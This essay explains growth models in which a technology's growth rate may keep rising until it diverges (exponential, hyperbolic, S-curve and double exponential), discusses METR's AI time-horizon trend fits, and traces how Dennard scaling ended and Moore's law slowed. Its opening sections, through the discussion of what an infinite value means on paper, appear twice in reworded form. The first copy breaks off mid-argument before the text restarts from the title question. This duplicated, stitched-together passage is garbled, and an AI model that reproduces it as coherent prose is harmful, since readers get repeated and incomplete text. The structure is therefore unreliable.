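# Can exponential technological trends diverge to infinite rates instead of slowing?

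## What does it mean for a trend to diverge?

Many technologies improve by roughly the same percentage every year for decades. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A forecast can extend such a trend in three broad ways. Improvement can continue at a steady percentage rate, it can slow, or the percentage rate can itself keep rising, in some cases so steeply that the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. A curve that does this diverges, or has a finite-time singularity. Divergence is a property of the equation, which can be useful even to someone who doesn't believe that transistor counts will become infinite.

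Steady growth, slowdown and divergence all come from the same simple equation with one number changed, though people arguing about where a trend is heading mostly compare the first two.

### One equation, three kinds of growth

Let A be the level of some technology, for instance the amount of computing that a dollar buys, and let dA/dt be the speed at which A rises. Suppose that this speed depends on the level already reached, because better technology helps people to improve it further. The simplest way to write that down is

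dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the feedback exponent p determines how much faster A rises when A is larger. If A doubles, its speed doubles when p is 1, quadruples when p is 2, and increases by only 41% when p is 1/2. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from this equation to study AI systems that help build their successors. Grosjean and Huillet (2016), in *Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models*, solve it as a model of population growth.

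The growth rate of A is its gain per year divided by its current level. Dividing the equation by A shows that this rate is kA^(p−1).

When p equals 1, the growth rate does not depend on A and stays at k. This is exponential growth, A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. The doubling time is also constant, at about 0.69/k. At a growth rate of 35% a year, A doubles about every two years, the pace of Moore's law.

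For p below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. A still eventually passes every level, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When p is 0, A grows linearly.

When p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, so each doubling takes less time than the last. These times shrink by a constant factor, so their sum is finite, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 2. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time.

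To find out when that time is up, collect everything containing A on one side of the equation and integrate. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, a paper of 2024, uses the same method, separation of variables. For p above 1 the result is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) − (p−1)kt]^(−1/(p−1))

The bracket starts out positive and falls steadily with time. Because the exponent outside it is negative, A becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, which happens at the date

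T = A₀^(1−p) / [(p−1)k] = 1 / [(p−1) × starting growth rate]

By the second form, a quantity now growing at 35% a year will diverge in 1/0.35, or 2.86, years if p = 2, in 28.6 years if p = 1.1, and in 286 years if p = 1.01. Small changes in p therefore move the date a great deal, which is a problem when p has to be estimated from noisy data. The date also depends on where the quantity starts, which is why Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, call the singularity "movable". *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture* attributes the divergence to the growth rate, which increases in proportion to its own square whenever p is above 1.

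These curves are hyperbolic. When p = 2, A is proportional to one over the time left before T, and for other values of p, it is proportional to a power of that.

Exponential growth is the exact border between slowing and diverging. Grosjean and Huillet call it the "discriminating" regime and note that the transition is sharp; economists call it a knife-edge. It requires p to be exactly 1, which is a little odd because steady percentage growth feels like the default. Near-exponential trends need not be rare, though. If three quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 35% a year, with p at 0.98, 1 and 1.02, they will have gone through 9.5, 10.1 and 10.9 doublings after twenty years, a difference that would be hard to detect in most real records.

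### S-curves and double exponentials

Two more curves complete the set. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling. Its equation is the exponential one with a drag term subtracted:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here K is the ceiling. The drag cancels 1% of the growth when A is at a hundredth of K, half of it at half of K, and all of it at K. So for a long while the drag is too small to notice.

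Superexponential growth is growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. All hyperbolic growth is superexponential, but not all superexponential growth is hyperbolic. In double exponential growth, for example, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so the curve eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but stays finite on any given date. The equation dA/dt = kA^p can't produce double exponential growth, because its solutions diverge whenever p is above 1, but Ord gets it from a similar equation, dA/dt = A log(A).

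In the table below, all five quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 35% a year. Growth compounds continuously, so the exponential reaches 1.42 after a year, not 1.35. The S-curve has a ceiling of 10, and the double exponential's growth rate itself grows at 35% a year, also compounded continuously.

| Curve | 1 year | 2 years | 2.8 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential (p = 1/2) | 1.38 | 1.82 | 2.22 | 7.6 |
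| S-curve | 1.41 | 1.95 | 2.48 | 8.4 |
| Exponential (p = 1) | 1.42 | 2.01 | 2.66 | 33 |
| Double exponential | 1.52 | 2.76 | 5.28 | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Hyperbolic (p = 2) | 1.54 | 3.33 | 50 | infinite at 2.86 years |

After one year the exponential and the hyperbola are 8% apart. After two years the gap is large, but by then 70% of the time before the hyperbola diverges has passed. The hyperbola's first doubling takes 1.43 years, its second 0.71 and its third 0.36.

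### Telling the curves apart

The usual tool is a logarithmic chart, on which equal vertical distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. The slope is the growth rate, so an exponential is a straight line. Growth with p below 1 keeps rising but gets flatter. An S-curve is straight at first and then flattens towards its ceiling. Double exponential and hyperbolic curves both bend upwards, and the hyperbola eventually goes vertical.

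Another way to recognize a hyperbola is to plot 1/A. When p = 2, the plot is a straight line that falls to zero at T, whereas the reciprocal of an exponential keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

Neither chart helps much when the bend is gentle. With p = 1.1 and the same 35% start, the curve reaches 74 after ten years, against 33 for the exponential, and the doubling time falls from 2 years to 1.3. Ten years of clean data would reveal the bend, but a few bad measurements, or a change halfway through in how people measure A, might hide it. Two upward-bending curves are even harder to tell apart. *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation*, a study of runaway prices, notes that a power-law singularity is practically indistinguishable from a double exponential until the critical date is very close.

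AI offers a recent example of confusion between an exponential and an S-curve. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes with a stated success rate, here 50%. METR fitted an exponential with a doubling time of seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models from the same data and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025, already in the past. The S-curve had an error of 27 on the paper's measure, against 340 for METR's exponential. But the comparison isn't fair, as the paper acknowledges. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling equal weight, while the S-curve minimised the error in the raw horizon, which the last few models dominate. The paper's broader point, that data alone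 cannot rule out either curve, holds up better than its fit.

Waiting for more data can settle such a dispute, because an S-curve never rises above twice its height at the midpoint. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That is over four times METR's January figure for GPT-5, a model released two months after the supposed midpoint. This rules out that particular S-curve, but a later one with a higher ceiling is still possible.

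### What infinity on paper means

The hyperbola with p = 2 passes 1,000 about one day before its divergence date, T, and passes a million about 90 seconds before T. No chip factory or research team works that fast, so the equation must stop describing the world before T.

Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* reports an argument by the economists Hakenes and Irmen that only exponential growth, p = 1, is an acceptable model of knowledge. They argue that knowledge can't become infinite in finite time, which excludes p above 1, and that it shouldn't start from zero at a finite date in the past, which excludes p below 1. (The p = 1/2 curve in the table does start from zero, 5.7 years before the table begins.) Sandberg replies that a simplified model shouldn't be required to hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, and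 physicists interpret these as points where the theory stops applying.

I find no good answer to this reply, and it cuts against the exponential too. 

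## What does it mean for a trend to diverge?

Many technologies improve by roughly the same percentage every year for decades. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Such a trend can continue in three broad ways. The percentage rate of improvement can stay the same, fall, or keep rising, in some cases so steeply that the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. A curve that reaches infinity this way diverges, which mathematicians also call having a finite-time singularity. Divergence is a property of an equation, and people can find the equation useful without believing that transistor counts will become infinite.

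When people argue about where a trend is heading, they mostly compare steady growth with slowdown. Divergence is a third possible outcome, and the same simple equation produces all three, depending on the value of one number.

### One equation, three kinds of growth

Let A be the level of some technology, for instance the amount of computing that a dollar buys, and let dA/dt be the speed at which A rises. Suppose that this speed depends on the present level, because better technology helps people to improve it further. The simplest way to write that down is

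dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the feedback exponent p sets how much faster A rises when A is larger. If A doubles, its speed doubles when p is 1, quadruples when p is 2, and rises by 41% when p is 1/2. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from this equation to study AI systems that help build their successors. Grosjean and Huillet (2016), in *Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models*, solve it to study growing populations.

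The growth rate is how much A gains per year as a share of its current level. Dividing the equation by A gives a growth rate of kA^(p−1).

When p equals 1, A drops out and the growth rate stays at k. This is exponential growth, A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. The doubling time is also constant, at 0.69/k. At a growth rate of 35% a year, A doubles about every two years, the pace of Moore's law.

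When p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. A still eventually passes every level, however low p is. When p is 0, A grows in a straight line.

For p above 1, the growth rate rises with A, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so their sum is finite, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time.

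To find out when that time is up, collect everything containing A on one side of the equation and integrate, a method that *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) applies to the same equation. For p above 1 the result is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) − (p−1)kt]^(−1/(p−1))

The bracket starts out positive and falls steadily with time. Because the exponent outside it is negative, A becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, which happens at the date

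T = A₀^(1−p) / [(p−1)k] = 1 / [(p−1) × starting growth rate]

By the second form, a quantity growing at 35% a year diverges in 1/0.35, or 2.86, years if p = 2, in 28.6 years if p = 1.1, and in 286 years if p = 1.01. Small changes in p move the date a great deal, which makes it hard to predict when p is estimated from noisy data. The date also depends on the quantity's starting value, which is why Johansen and Sornette (2001) call the singularity "movable" in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*. *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture* attributes the divergence to the growth rate, which increases in proportion to its own square whenever p is above 1.

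These curves are hyperbolic. When p = 2, A is proportional to one over the time left before T, and other values of p give a power of that.

Exponential growth sits exactly on the border between slowing and diverging. Grosjean and Huillet call it the "discriminating" regime and note that the transition is sharp; economists call it a knife-edge. It requires p to be exactly 1, even though steady percentage growth can seem like the default. Near-exponential trends need not be rare, though. Suppose three quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 35% a year, with p at 0.98, 1 and 1.02. After twenty years they have gone through 9.5, 10.1 and 10.9 doublings, a difference that would be hard to detect in most real records.

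### S-curves and double exponentials

An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling. Its equation is the exponential one with a drag term subtracted:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here K is the ceiling. The drag cancels 1% of the growth when A is a hundredth of K, half when A is half of K, and all of it when A reaches K. So for a long time the drag is there but too small to notice.

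Superexponential growth is growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. Hyperbolic growth is one kind, and double exponential growth is another. In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so the curve eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but is still finite on any given date. The equation dA/dt = kA^p can't produce this kind of growth, because its solutions diverge for every p above 1, but Ord gets it from a similar equation, dA/dt = A log(A).

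In the table below, all five quantities start at 1 with a growth rate of 35% a year. The rate compounds continuously, so the exponential reaches 1.42 after a year rather than 1.35. The S-curve has a ceiling of 10, and the double exponential's growth rate itself rises at a continuous 35% a year.

| Curve | 1 year | 2 years | 2.8 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential (p = 1/2) | 1.38 | 1.82 | 2.22 | 7.6 |
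| S-curve | 1.41 | 1.95 | 2.48 | 8.4 |
| Exponential (p = 1) | 1.42 | 2.01 | 2.66 | 33 |
| Double exponential | 1.52 | 2.76 | 5.28 | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Hyperbolic (p = 2) | 1.54 | 3.33 | 50 | infinite at 2.86 years |

After one year the exponential and the hyperbola are 8% apart. After two years the gap is large, but by then 70% of the time before the hyperbola becomes infinite has passed. The hyperbola's first doubling takes 1.43 years, its second 0.71 and its third 0.36.

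### Telling the curves apart

Growth curves are usually compared on a logarithmic chart, where equal vertical distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. The slope of a curve is its growth rate, so an exponential is a straight line. Growth with p below 1 keeps rising but gets steadily flatter. An S-curve starts out straight and then levels off at its ceiling. Double exponential and hyperbolic curves both bend upwards, and the hyperbolic curve eventually becomes vertical.

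Another way to recognize a hyperbola is to plot 1/A. With p = 2, the plot is a straight line that slopes down and reaches zero at T, whereas the reciprocal of an exponential keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

A gentle bend is hard to see on either chart. With p = 1.1 and the same 35% start, the curve reaches 74 after ten years, against 33 for the exponential, and its doubling time falls from 2 years to 1.3. Ten years of clean data would reveal the difference, but a few bad measurements, or a change halfway through in how people measure A, might hide it. Two upward-bending curves are even harder to tell apart. *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation*, a study of runaway prices, notes that a hyperbola is practically indistinguishable from a double exponential until the critical date is very close.

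The same problem arises in AI, where both an exponential and an S-curve have recently been fitted to the same data. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that the model completes with a stated success rate, here 50%. METR fitted an exponential with a doubling time of seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) took 15 leading models from the same data and fitted an S-curve, whose midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, already in the past. The S-curve had the smaller error, 27 against 340 on the paper's measure, but the comparison isn't fair, as the paper acknowledges. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling equal weight, while the S-curve minimised the error in the raw horizon, where the last few models dominate.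 The paper's broader point, that data alone cannot rule out either curve, is more convincing than its fit.

Later data can rule out a particular S-curve, because a curve of this kind never rises above twice its height at the midpoint. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That is over four times METR's January figure for GPT-5, which came out two months after the supposed midpoint, and it more or less rules out this S-curve. An S-curve with a later midpoint and a higher ceiling is still possible.

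### What infinity on paper means

The hyperbola with p = 2 passes 1,000 about one day before it diverges at T, and a million 90 seconds before. No chip factory or research team works that fast, so the equation must stop describing the world before T.

Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes an argument by the economists Hakenes and Irmen against models of knowledge growth that diverge. They argued that knowledge can't become infinite in finite time, which excludes p above 1, and shouldn't rise from zero at a finite date in the past, which excludes p below 1. (The p = 1/2 curve in the table does rise from zero, 5.7 years before the start.) That leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg replies that a simplified model shouldn't be required to hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, which mark the limits of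 where the theories apply.

An exponential model needs that reply just as much. Even a civilisation that spreads through space at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only as the cube of time, so exponential growth in anything that uses up resources must also end. A hyperbola will probably stop fitting at an earlier date, but not necessarily at a lower level. Ord points out that a hyperbola that fits for only a short period can still fit across an enormous range of levels.

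Whether an infinite value is absurd also depends on what A measures. Ord's example is the mean time between a system's failures, which becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes. This is not paradoxical, because the share of correct answers simply reaches 100% at the same time. Johansen and Sornette give an equation whose solution is still finite at the critical date, although its growth rate is infinite.

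The choice of measure can also change the apparent kind of growth. Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018) reproduces Felten's chart of computer chess, in which playing strength on the Elo rating scale rises in nearly a straight line for over 30 years while computing power grows exponentially. Felten takes this to mean that exponential inputs produced only linear progress. Ord objects to such claims, arguing that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so the same record is exponential on the underlying scale. Taking the logarithm does not remove a divergence, however. If A follows the equation with p = 2, its logarithm x follows dx/dt = ke^x, which *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* also solves, and x becomes infinite on the same date as A.

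### Other meanings of "singularity"

Outside mathematics, "singularity" is used more loosely. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Sandberg counts nine senses in later literature. Some describe growth, including accelerating change, technology that improves itself, and an "intelligence explosion" in which smart machines design smarter ones. Others describe consequences, including the arrival of superhuman intelligence, a horizon past which nobody can predict, a shift to new forms of organisation, and a crisis of complexity. Another is the midpoint of an S-curve, where growth begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of divergence. Only infinite progress in finite time matches the mathematical meaning, and Sandberg notes that few people, if any, find it plausible.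 The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007) uses a simpler scheme of three schools, accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, none of which requires an infinite rate.

Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first essay in Felten's series, rejects the word "singularity" in its literal sense. A true singularity would require the doubling time of machine intelligence to shrink to zero. Felten knows of no theoretical basis for expecting that, and adds that virtually nothing in nature or society grows superexponentially. The second post treats faster-than-exponential growth as ruled out and discusses exponentials.

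That step is too quick. Felten himself had observed that ordinary superexponential growth doesn't produce a singularity, so ruling out an infinite rate doesn't rule out double exponential growth, or hyperbolic growth that breaks down before its singularity date. In the comments under the first essay, Paul Christiano also disputed the factual claim. He wrote that world population once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He agreed that growth rates can't rise forever. The open question was whether growth could still reach 10% or even 100% a year before running into the limits of technology and resources.

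## How did transistor scaling proceed, and why did it slow?

Moore's law began as a claim about cost. Manufacturers print all the components of an integrated circuit together on one piece of silicon, so adding components lowers the cost of each one. But it also makes it more likely that a defect ruins the circuit, so the cost per component is lowest at some intermediate number. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) put that number at 50. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much.

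The number of components per chip had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years, so he predicted 65,000 components by 1975. He had very little data. Computer History Museum's *1965* counts five points on his chart, and Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, accepts only four because the 1959 point is a single transistor. Moore also wrote that in the short term the rate could be expected to continue, "if not to increase", so the first version of the law allowed for acceleration.

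The forecast held, and ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, split the 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959 into three factors (Moore 1975, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*). Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "device and circuit cleverness", mostly from wasting less of the surface on the gaps and wiring between components. Moore thought cleverness could add another factor of four at most, because the newest memory chips had little wasted space left. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. Larger chips and finer lines alone account for 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years, which roughly agrees with his estimate.

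Moore himself was the first to slow the rate in Moore's law. The often-quoted doubling time of 18 months comes from his colleague David House, who was estimating computer speed and added the effect of faster transistors. Mollick (2006) contrasts this record with the law's reputation as "the only stable ruler" in a changing industry.

Chipmakers shrink transistors in generations. Each generation typically makes features about 30% smaller in both directions, which halves a transistor's area, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about a half. New generations arrived roughly every three years in the 1970s and 1980s and every two years afterwards, according to *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* (Bohr, 2007).

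### Dennard's scaling rules

The transistor in nearly all digital chips, the MOSFET, is a switch. Current flows through a short channel of silicon from one terminal, the source, to another, the drain. A third terminal, the gate, sits above the channel on a thin layer of insulator. When the voltage on the gate rises above a threshold, the channel conducts and the switch is on.

A manufacturer can't simply shorten the channel and leave the rest alone. If the voltage stays the same, the drain's electric field reaches further under the gate, and the gate loses control of the channel. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, solved this by changing everything together. Their rules use one scaling factor, κ:

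- Divide every length by κ, including the thickness of the insulator.
- Divide every voltage by κ.
- Multiply the doping by κ. Doping is the concentration of impurity atoms that give silicon its electrical properties.

An electric field is a voltage divided by a distance. Both fall by κ, so the field inside the transistor stays the same, and electrons move through it as fast as before. The other results follow in order:

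1. A transistor's area falls by κ², so κ² times as many fit on the same silicon.
2. The current through each transistor falls by κ.
3. Capacitance, the charge that a part must store for each volt, is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. It falls by κ²/κ, or κ.
4. The switching time is the charge to be moved divided by the current. The charge is capacitance times voltage, which falls by κ², and the current falls by κ, so the transistor switches κ times faster.
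5. Power is voltage times current, so each transistor uses κ² times less.
6. Each unit of area now holds κ² times as many transistors, and each uses κ² times less power. Power per unit area doesn't change.

For one generation, κ is about 1.4. The chip has twice as many transistors, they switch 40% faster, and the chip gets no hotter. Each switching event takes κ³, or about 2.8, times less energy.

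Dennard and his colleagues at IBM tested the rules with κ = 5. They shrank a transistor, reducing its channel from 5 micrometres to 1 and its insulator from 100 nanometres to 20. When they divided the larger device's voltages and currents by five, its curves closely matched those of the smaller one, although they thought the exact match in current was partly luck.

The scaling rules mattered so much because chips have to be cooled. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without them, adding transistors would eventually have melted the chip. Moore recognized part of this in 1965, when he wrote that smaller circuits could run faster at the same power per unit area.

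The 1974 paper describes two things that did not scale, wire delay and leakage, of which leakage mattered more. When a wire shrinks by a factor of κ, its cross-section falls by κ² but its length by only κ, so its resistance rises and signals take as long as before to cross it.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor doesn't switch off completely below its threshold. The current falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops, but how steeply it falls depends on temperature, not size. In principle, cooling a chip by the factor κ would help, but it would also change how easily electrons move through the silicon, so the rule for current would no longer hold. Dennard's team concluded that the problem was unavoidable in a device working at room temperature.

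Leakage was tiny while threshold voltages were high. In a hot chip, lowering the threshold by about 0.1 volts raises leakage tenfold, according to *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006). The 1-micrometre transistor of 1974 had a threshold of 0.4 volts. Another fivefold shrink under the same rules would have lowered that to 0.08 volts and multiplied the leakage of every idle transistor by more than a thousand.

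Once the threshold can't fall, the supply voltage can't fall much either, because a transistor is fast only when its supply is well above its threshold. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues) traces the supply voltage of microprocessors over about twenty years. It stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, while features shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5. Designers could postpone lowering it because they had switched to a circuit style called CMOS, which used about a tenth of the power. The voltage then fell in step with feature size until the 130-nanometre generation and barely moved afterwards, so the industry followed Dennard's voltage rule for only about a decade.

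Designers also used up the savings by roughly doubling clock frequency each generation. Faster transistors alone would have raised it by 40%, and the rest came from doing less work in each clock cycle. Power per unit area rose about 30-fold from the mid-1980s to 2005.

By the 90-nanometre generation, which ran at 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage made up a significant part of a fast chip's total power. Lowering the supply and threshold voltages again would have raised total power at a given speed. Horowitz and colleagues estimated that the best balance was for leakage power to be about 30% of switching power, so designers of modern chips deliberately accept some leakage.

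The insulator under the gate had also become so thin that electrons tunnelled through it. In 2007, Intel changed to a different insulating material, which could be thicker and still give the gate the same control. This reduced the tunnelling but did not solve the problem with the threshold voltage.

In their 1995 scaling guidelines, Davari, Dennard and Shahidi had already discussed both leaks and expected them to stay manageable until about 2004.

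### Why clock speeds stalled

If the voltage stays fixed as transistors shrink, they still switch faster, but each circuit's power use no longer falls. Twice as many circuits on the same area therefore use twice the power. Dennard and colleagues projected that power per unit area would rise fourfold over two generations.

Chips were already close to the limit of affordable cooling, so designers stopped raising clock speeds. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* gives the arithmetic. In each of the older generations, chips had twice as many transistors running 1.4 times faster, which required 2.8 times as many switching events per second. Power did not rise, because each unit of energy could also drive 2.8 times as many events. In later generations it could drive only twice as many, so doubling the transistors used the whole gain and left none for a faster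 clock.

Even the factor of two is generous, because it requires cutting the voltage by about 16% each generation. At constant voltage, the gain is only about 1.4 times. A keynote speaker quoted by insideHPC put the gain in performance per watt at about 1.3 times per generation, down from 2.8.

The clock speed of personal computers rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, then levelled off at about 3.5 gigahertz. Thompson (2020) compares a real 2018 chip, which had six processors running at 4 gigahertz, with a "dream chip" that would have run at about 270 gigahertz if the pace from 1985 to 2002 had continued.

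Transistor counts could keep rising because a chip can use more transistors without a faster clock. Designers put several processors, or cores, on each chip. A circuit uses less energy per operation when it runs slowly at a lower voltage, so two slow cores can do the work of one fast core using less power. But extra cores only help with work that a program can split among them. If 10% of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores will make it more than ten times faster, a limit called Amdahl's law.

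### Which measure slowed, and when

People use "Moore's law" to refer to at least seven quantities. While Dennard's scaling rules worked, all of them improved together, so the choice of measure made little difference. Then, over about ten years, they stopped improving together.

| Measure | Earlier pace | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Doubling every year until 1975 | Every two years since then, still on trend around 2017 |
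| Transistors per unit area | One generation every two years from the 1990s | About two and a half years from 2012, slower since |
| Clock speed | 25 megahertz in 1985, 3 gigahertz in 2002 | Almost flat since the early 2000s |
| Processor performance | 52% a year, 1994–2003 | 23% to 2011, 12% to 2015, 4% to 2018 |
| Performance per dollar | 48% a year, 1994–2004 | 29% to 2008, 8% to 2013 |
| Performance per watt | 2.8 times per generation | About 1.3 times after the mid-2000s |
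| Cost per transistor | A tenfold fall in five years, in Moore's 1965 forecast | Slower falls, and in dispute from the early 2010s |

The two rows on performance and performance per dollar are Thompson's figures. His performance figures imply a doubling time of 1.7 years in the first period and about 18 years in the last. Performance per dollar doubled every 1.8 years at first and every nine years by 2008–2013. These figures cover general-purpose processors, and graphics chips gained more on work that suits them.

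Of the scaling measures, transistor count appears to have stayed closest to its historical trend, partly because of how people count. Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023) plots the highest count for any microprocessor in each year, so a few very large chips can keep the trend going. Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* found that counts were still growing exponentially, led by AMD's Epyc with 19 billion transistors. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 in 1971, so the count doubled about 23 times in 46 years, or once every two years. However, the Epyc combines four pieces of silicon in one package. Rupp also mentions Nvidia's GP100 graphics chip, which has 15 billion transistors on a single piece, so the trend still holds for single pieces of silicon, but only with a very large chip.

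Transistor density is closer to what most people mean by shrinking, and its growth slowed earlier. Intel acknowledged in 2015 that its pace had slipped starting around 2012 and that a new generation was taking closer to two and a half years, according to A Medley of Potpourri (2018), a blog that reprints Wikipedia's account.

Single-processor speed also kept improving, but only slightly. Rupp, in *40 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, attributes these gains to better power management and to clocks that speed up briefly when the chip has power to spare.

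### The cost of a plant and the cost of a transistor

Apart from the physical limit on voltage, the limit on scaling is cost, which rises because each generation needs more precise machines, purer materials and more manufacturing steps. Brooks put the cost of a chip plant at about $7 billion in 2017. In 2024 TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, priced three planned plants in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or over $20 billion each. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since plants differ in size and building in America costs more, but they fit Rock's law, an old industry rule of thumb that the cost of a plant doubles every four years.

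The plant cost per transistor falls as long as transistor density rises faster than the cost of a plant. Suppose a plant processes the same number of silicon wafers each year, its cost doubles every four years, and the number of transistors on each wafer doubles every two. Over four years the plant costs twice as much and makes four times as many transistors, so its cost per transistor halves. If density takes four years to double, the plant's cost per transistor stays the same, and if density takes longer, that cost rises.

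Slower growth in density can thus slow the fall in cost per transistor, and by the early 2010s some industry analysts argued that it already had. They calculated that transistors had stopped getting cheaper at around the 28-nanometre generation, while Intel maintained that its own were still getting cheaper. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because manufacturers don't publish their wafer costs. Hennessey (2020) listed the slower fall in cost per transistor among the changes facing chip designers, and added that even unused transistors now cost money. This matters because designers had been using spare transistors freely for small gains in speed.

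### The 2015 roadmap and the chips of 2026

For many years chipmakers planned around a shared forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which tended to be optimistic about transistor size. Between the 2005 and 2013 editions, the forecast date for reaching a given gate length slipped by three years and then by five. The last edition, from 2015, forecast that gates would stop shrinking after 2021, at a length of about 10 nanometres, because further shrinking would no longer be economical. Manufacturers would then increase density by building upwards.

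Measured by gate length, the forecast has held up well, and gates may have stalled slightly above the predicted length. The forecast failed if we go by the names of the chip generations, but these names no longer describe the size of anything on the chip. TSMC began volume production of "5-nanometre" chips in 2020, "3-nanometre" chips at the end of 2022 and "2-nanometre" chips at the end of 2025. IBM's experimental "2-nanometre" chip of 2021 had gates 12 nanometres long.

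Transistor density has continued to rise, but slowly. TSMC reports that density for a typical mix of logic, memory and other circuits rose about 30% from the 5-nanometre generation to an improved 3-nanometre one, and about 15% more from there to 2 nanometres. That is a total gain of about 50% in five and a half years, whereas doubling every two years would have given a nearly sevenfold increase. Logic circuits improved more than the average, while memory cells almost stopped shrinking.

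The roadmap was also right that chipmakers would build upwards. In the 2-nanometre generation, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets with the gate wrapped around each one, which gives the gate better control of the channel in the same area. Chipmakers also join several pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, close to what doubling every two years since 1971 would predict, but it needs two pieces of silicon, each about as large as a lithography machine can print.

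It is less clear whether transistors are still getting cheaper. A 2-nanometre wafer holds about 15% more transistors than a 3-nanometre one, so the cost per transistor falls only if the wafer price rises by less than about 15%. Press estimates of the increase range from about 10% to 50%, so the cost per transistor is probably flat or rising. Each transistor also uses less power, which many buyers consider worth paying for.

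### Has Moore's law ended?

In 2017 the roboticist Brooks argued that transistor shrinking was approaching a physical limit. He explained that shrinking had worked because a digital circuit only has to distinguish yes from no, like someone checking whether there is a pile of sand on a table. Half the sand does just as well, and the halving can go on until a single grain is left. Features 5 nanometres wide would be only about 20 silicon atoms across, and Brooks argued that much below this, quantum effects take over. He knew that graphics chips kept the chart of calculations per dollar rising, but regarded that as a change of definition.

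Nintil's *Progress in semiconductors, or Moore's law is not dead yet* argues that Moore's law has not ended, and considers the objection that single-core speed is the fair test. Some everyday software, including much of what a web browser does, can use only one core at a time, so extra cores make little difference to it.

The heads of two chip companies also disagreed. In September 2022, Jensen Huang of Nvidia considered Moore's law dead, while Pat Gelsinger of Intel took the opposite view, according to doc.surf's copy of the Wikipedia article *Moore's law*. Both had a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia sells specialised chips as the alternative to waiting for better transistors and Intel was spending heavily on new manufacturing processes.

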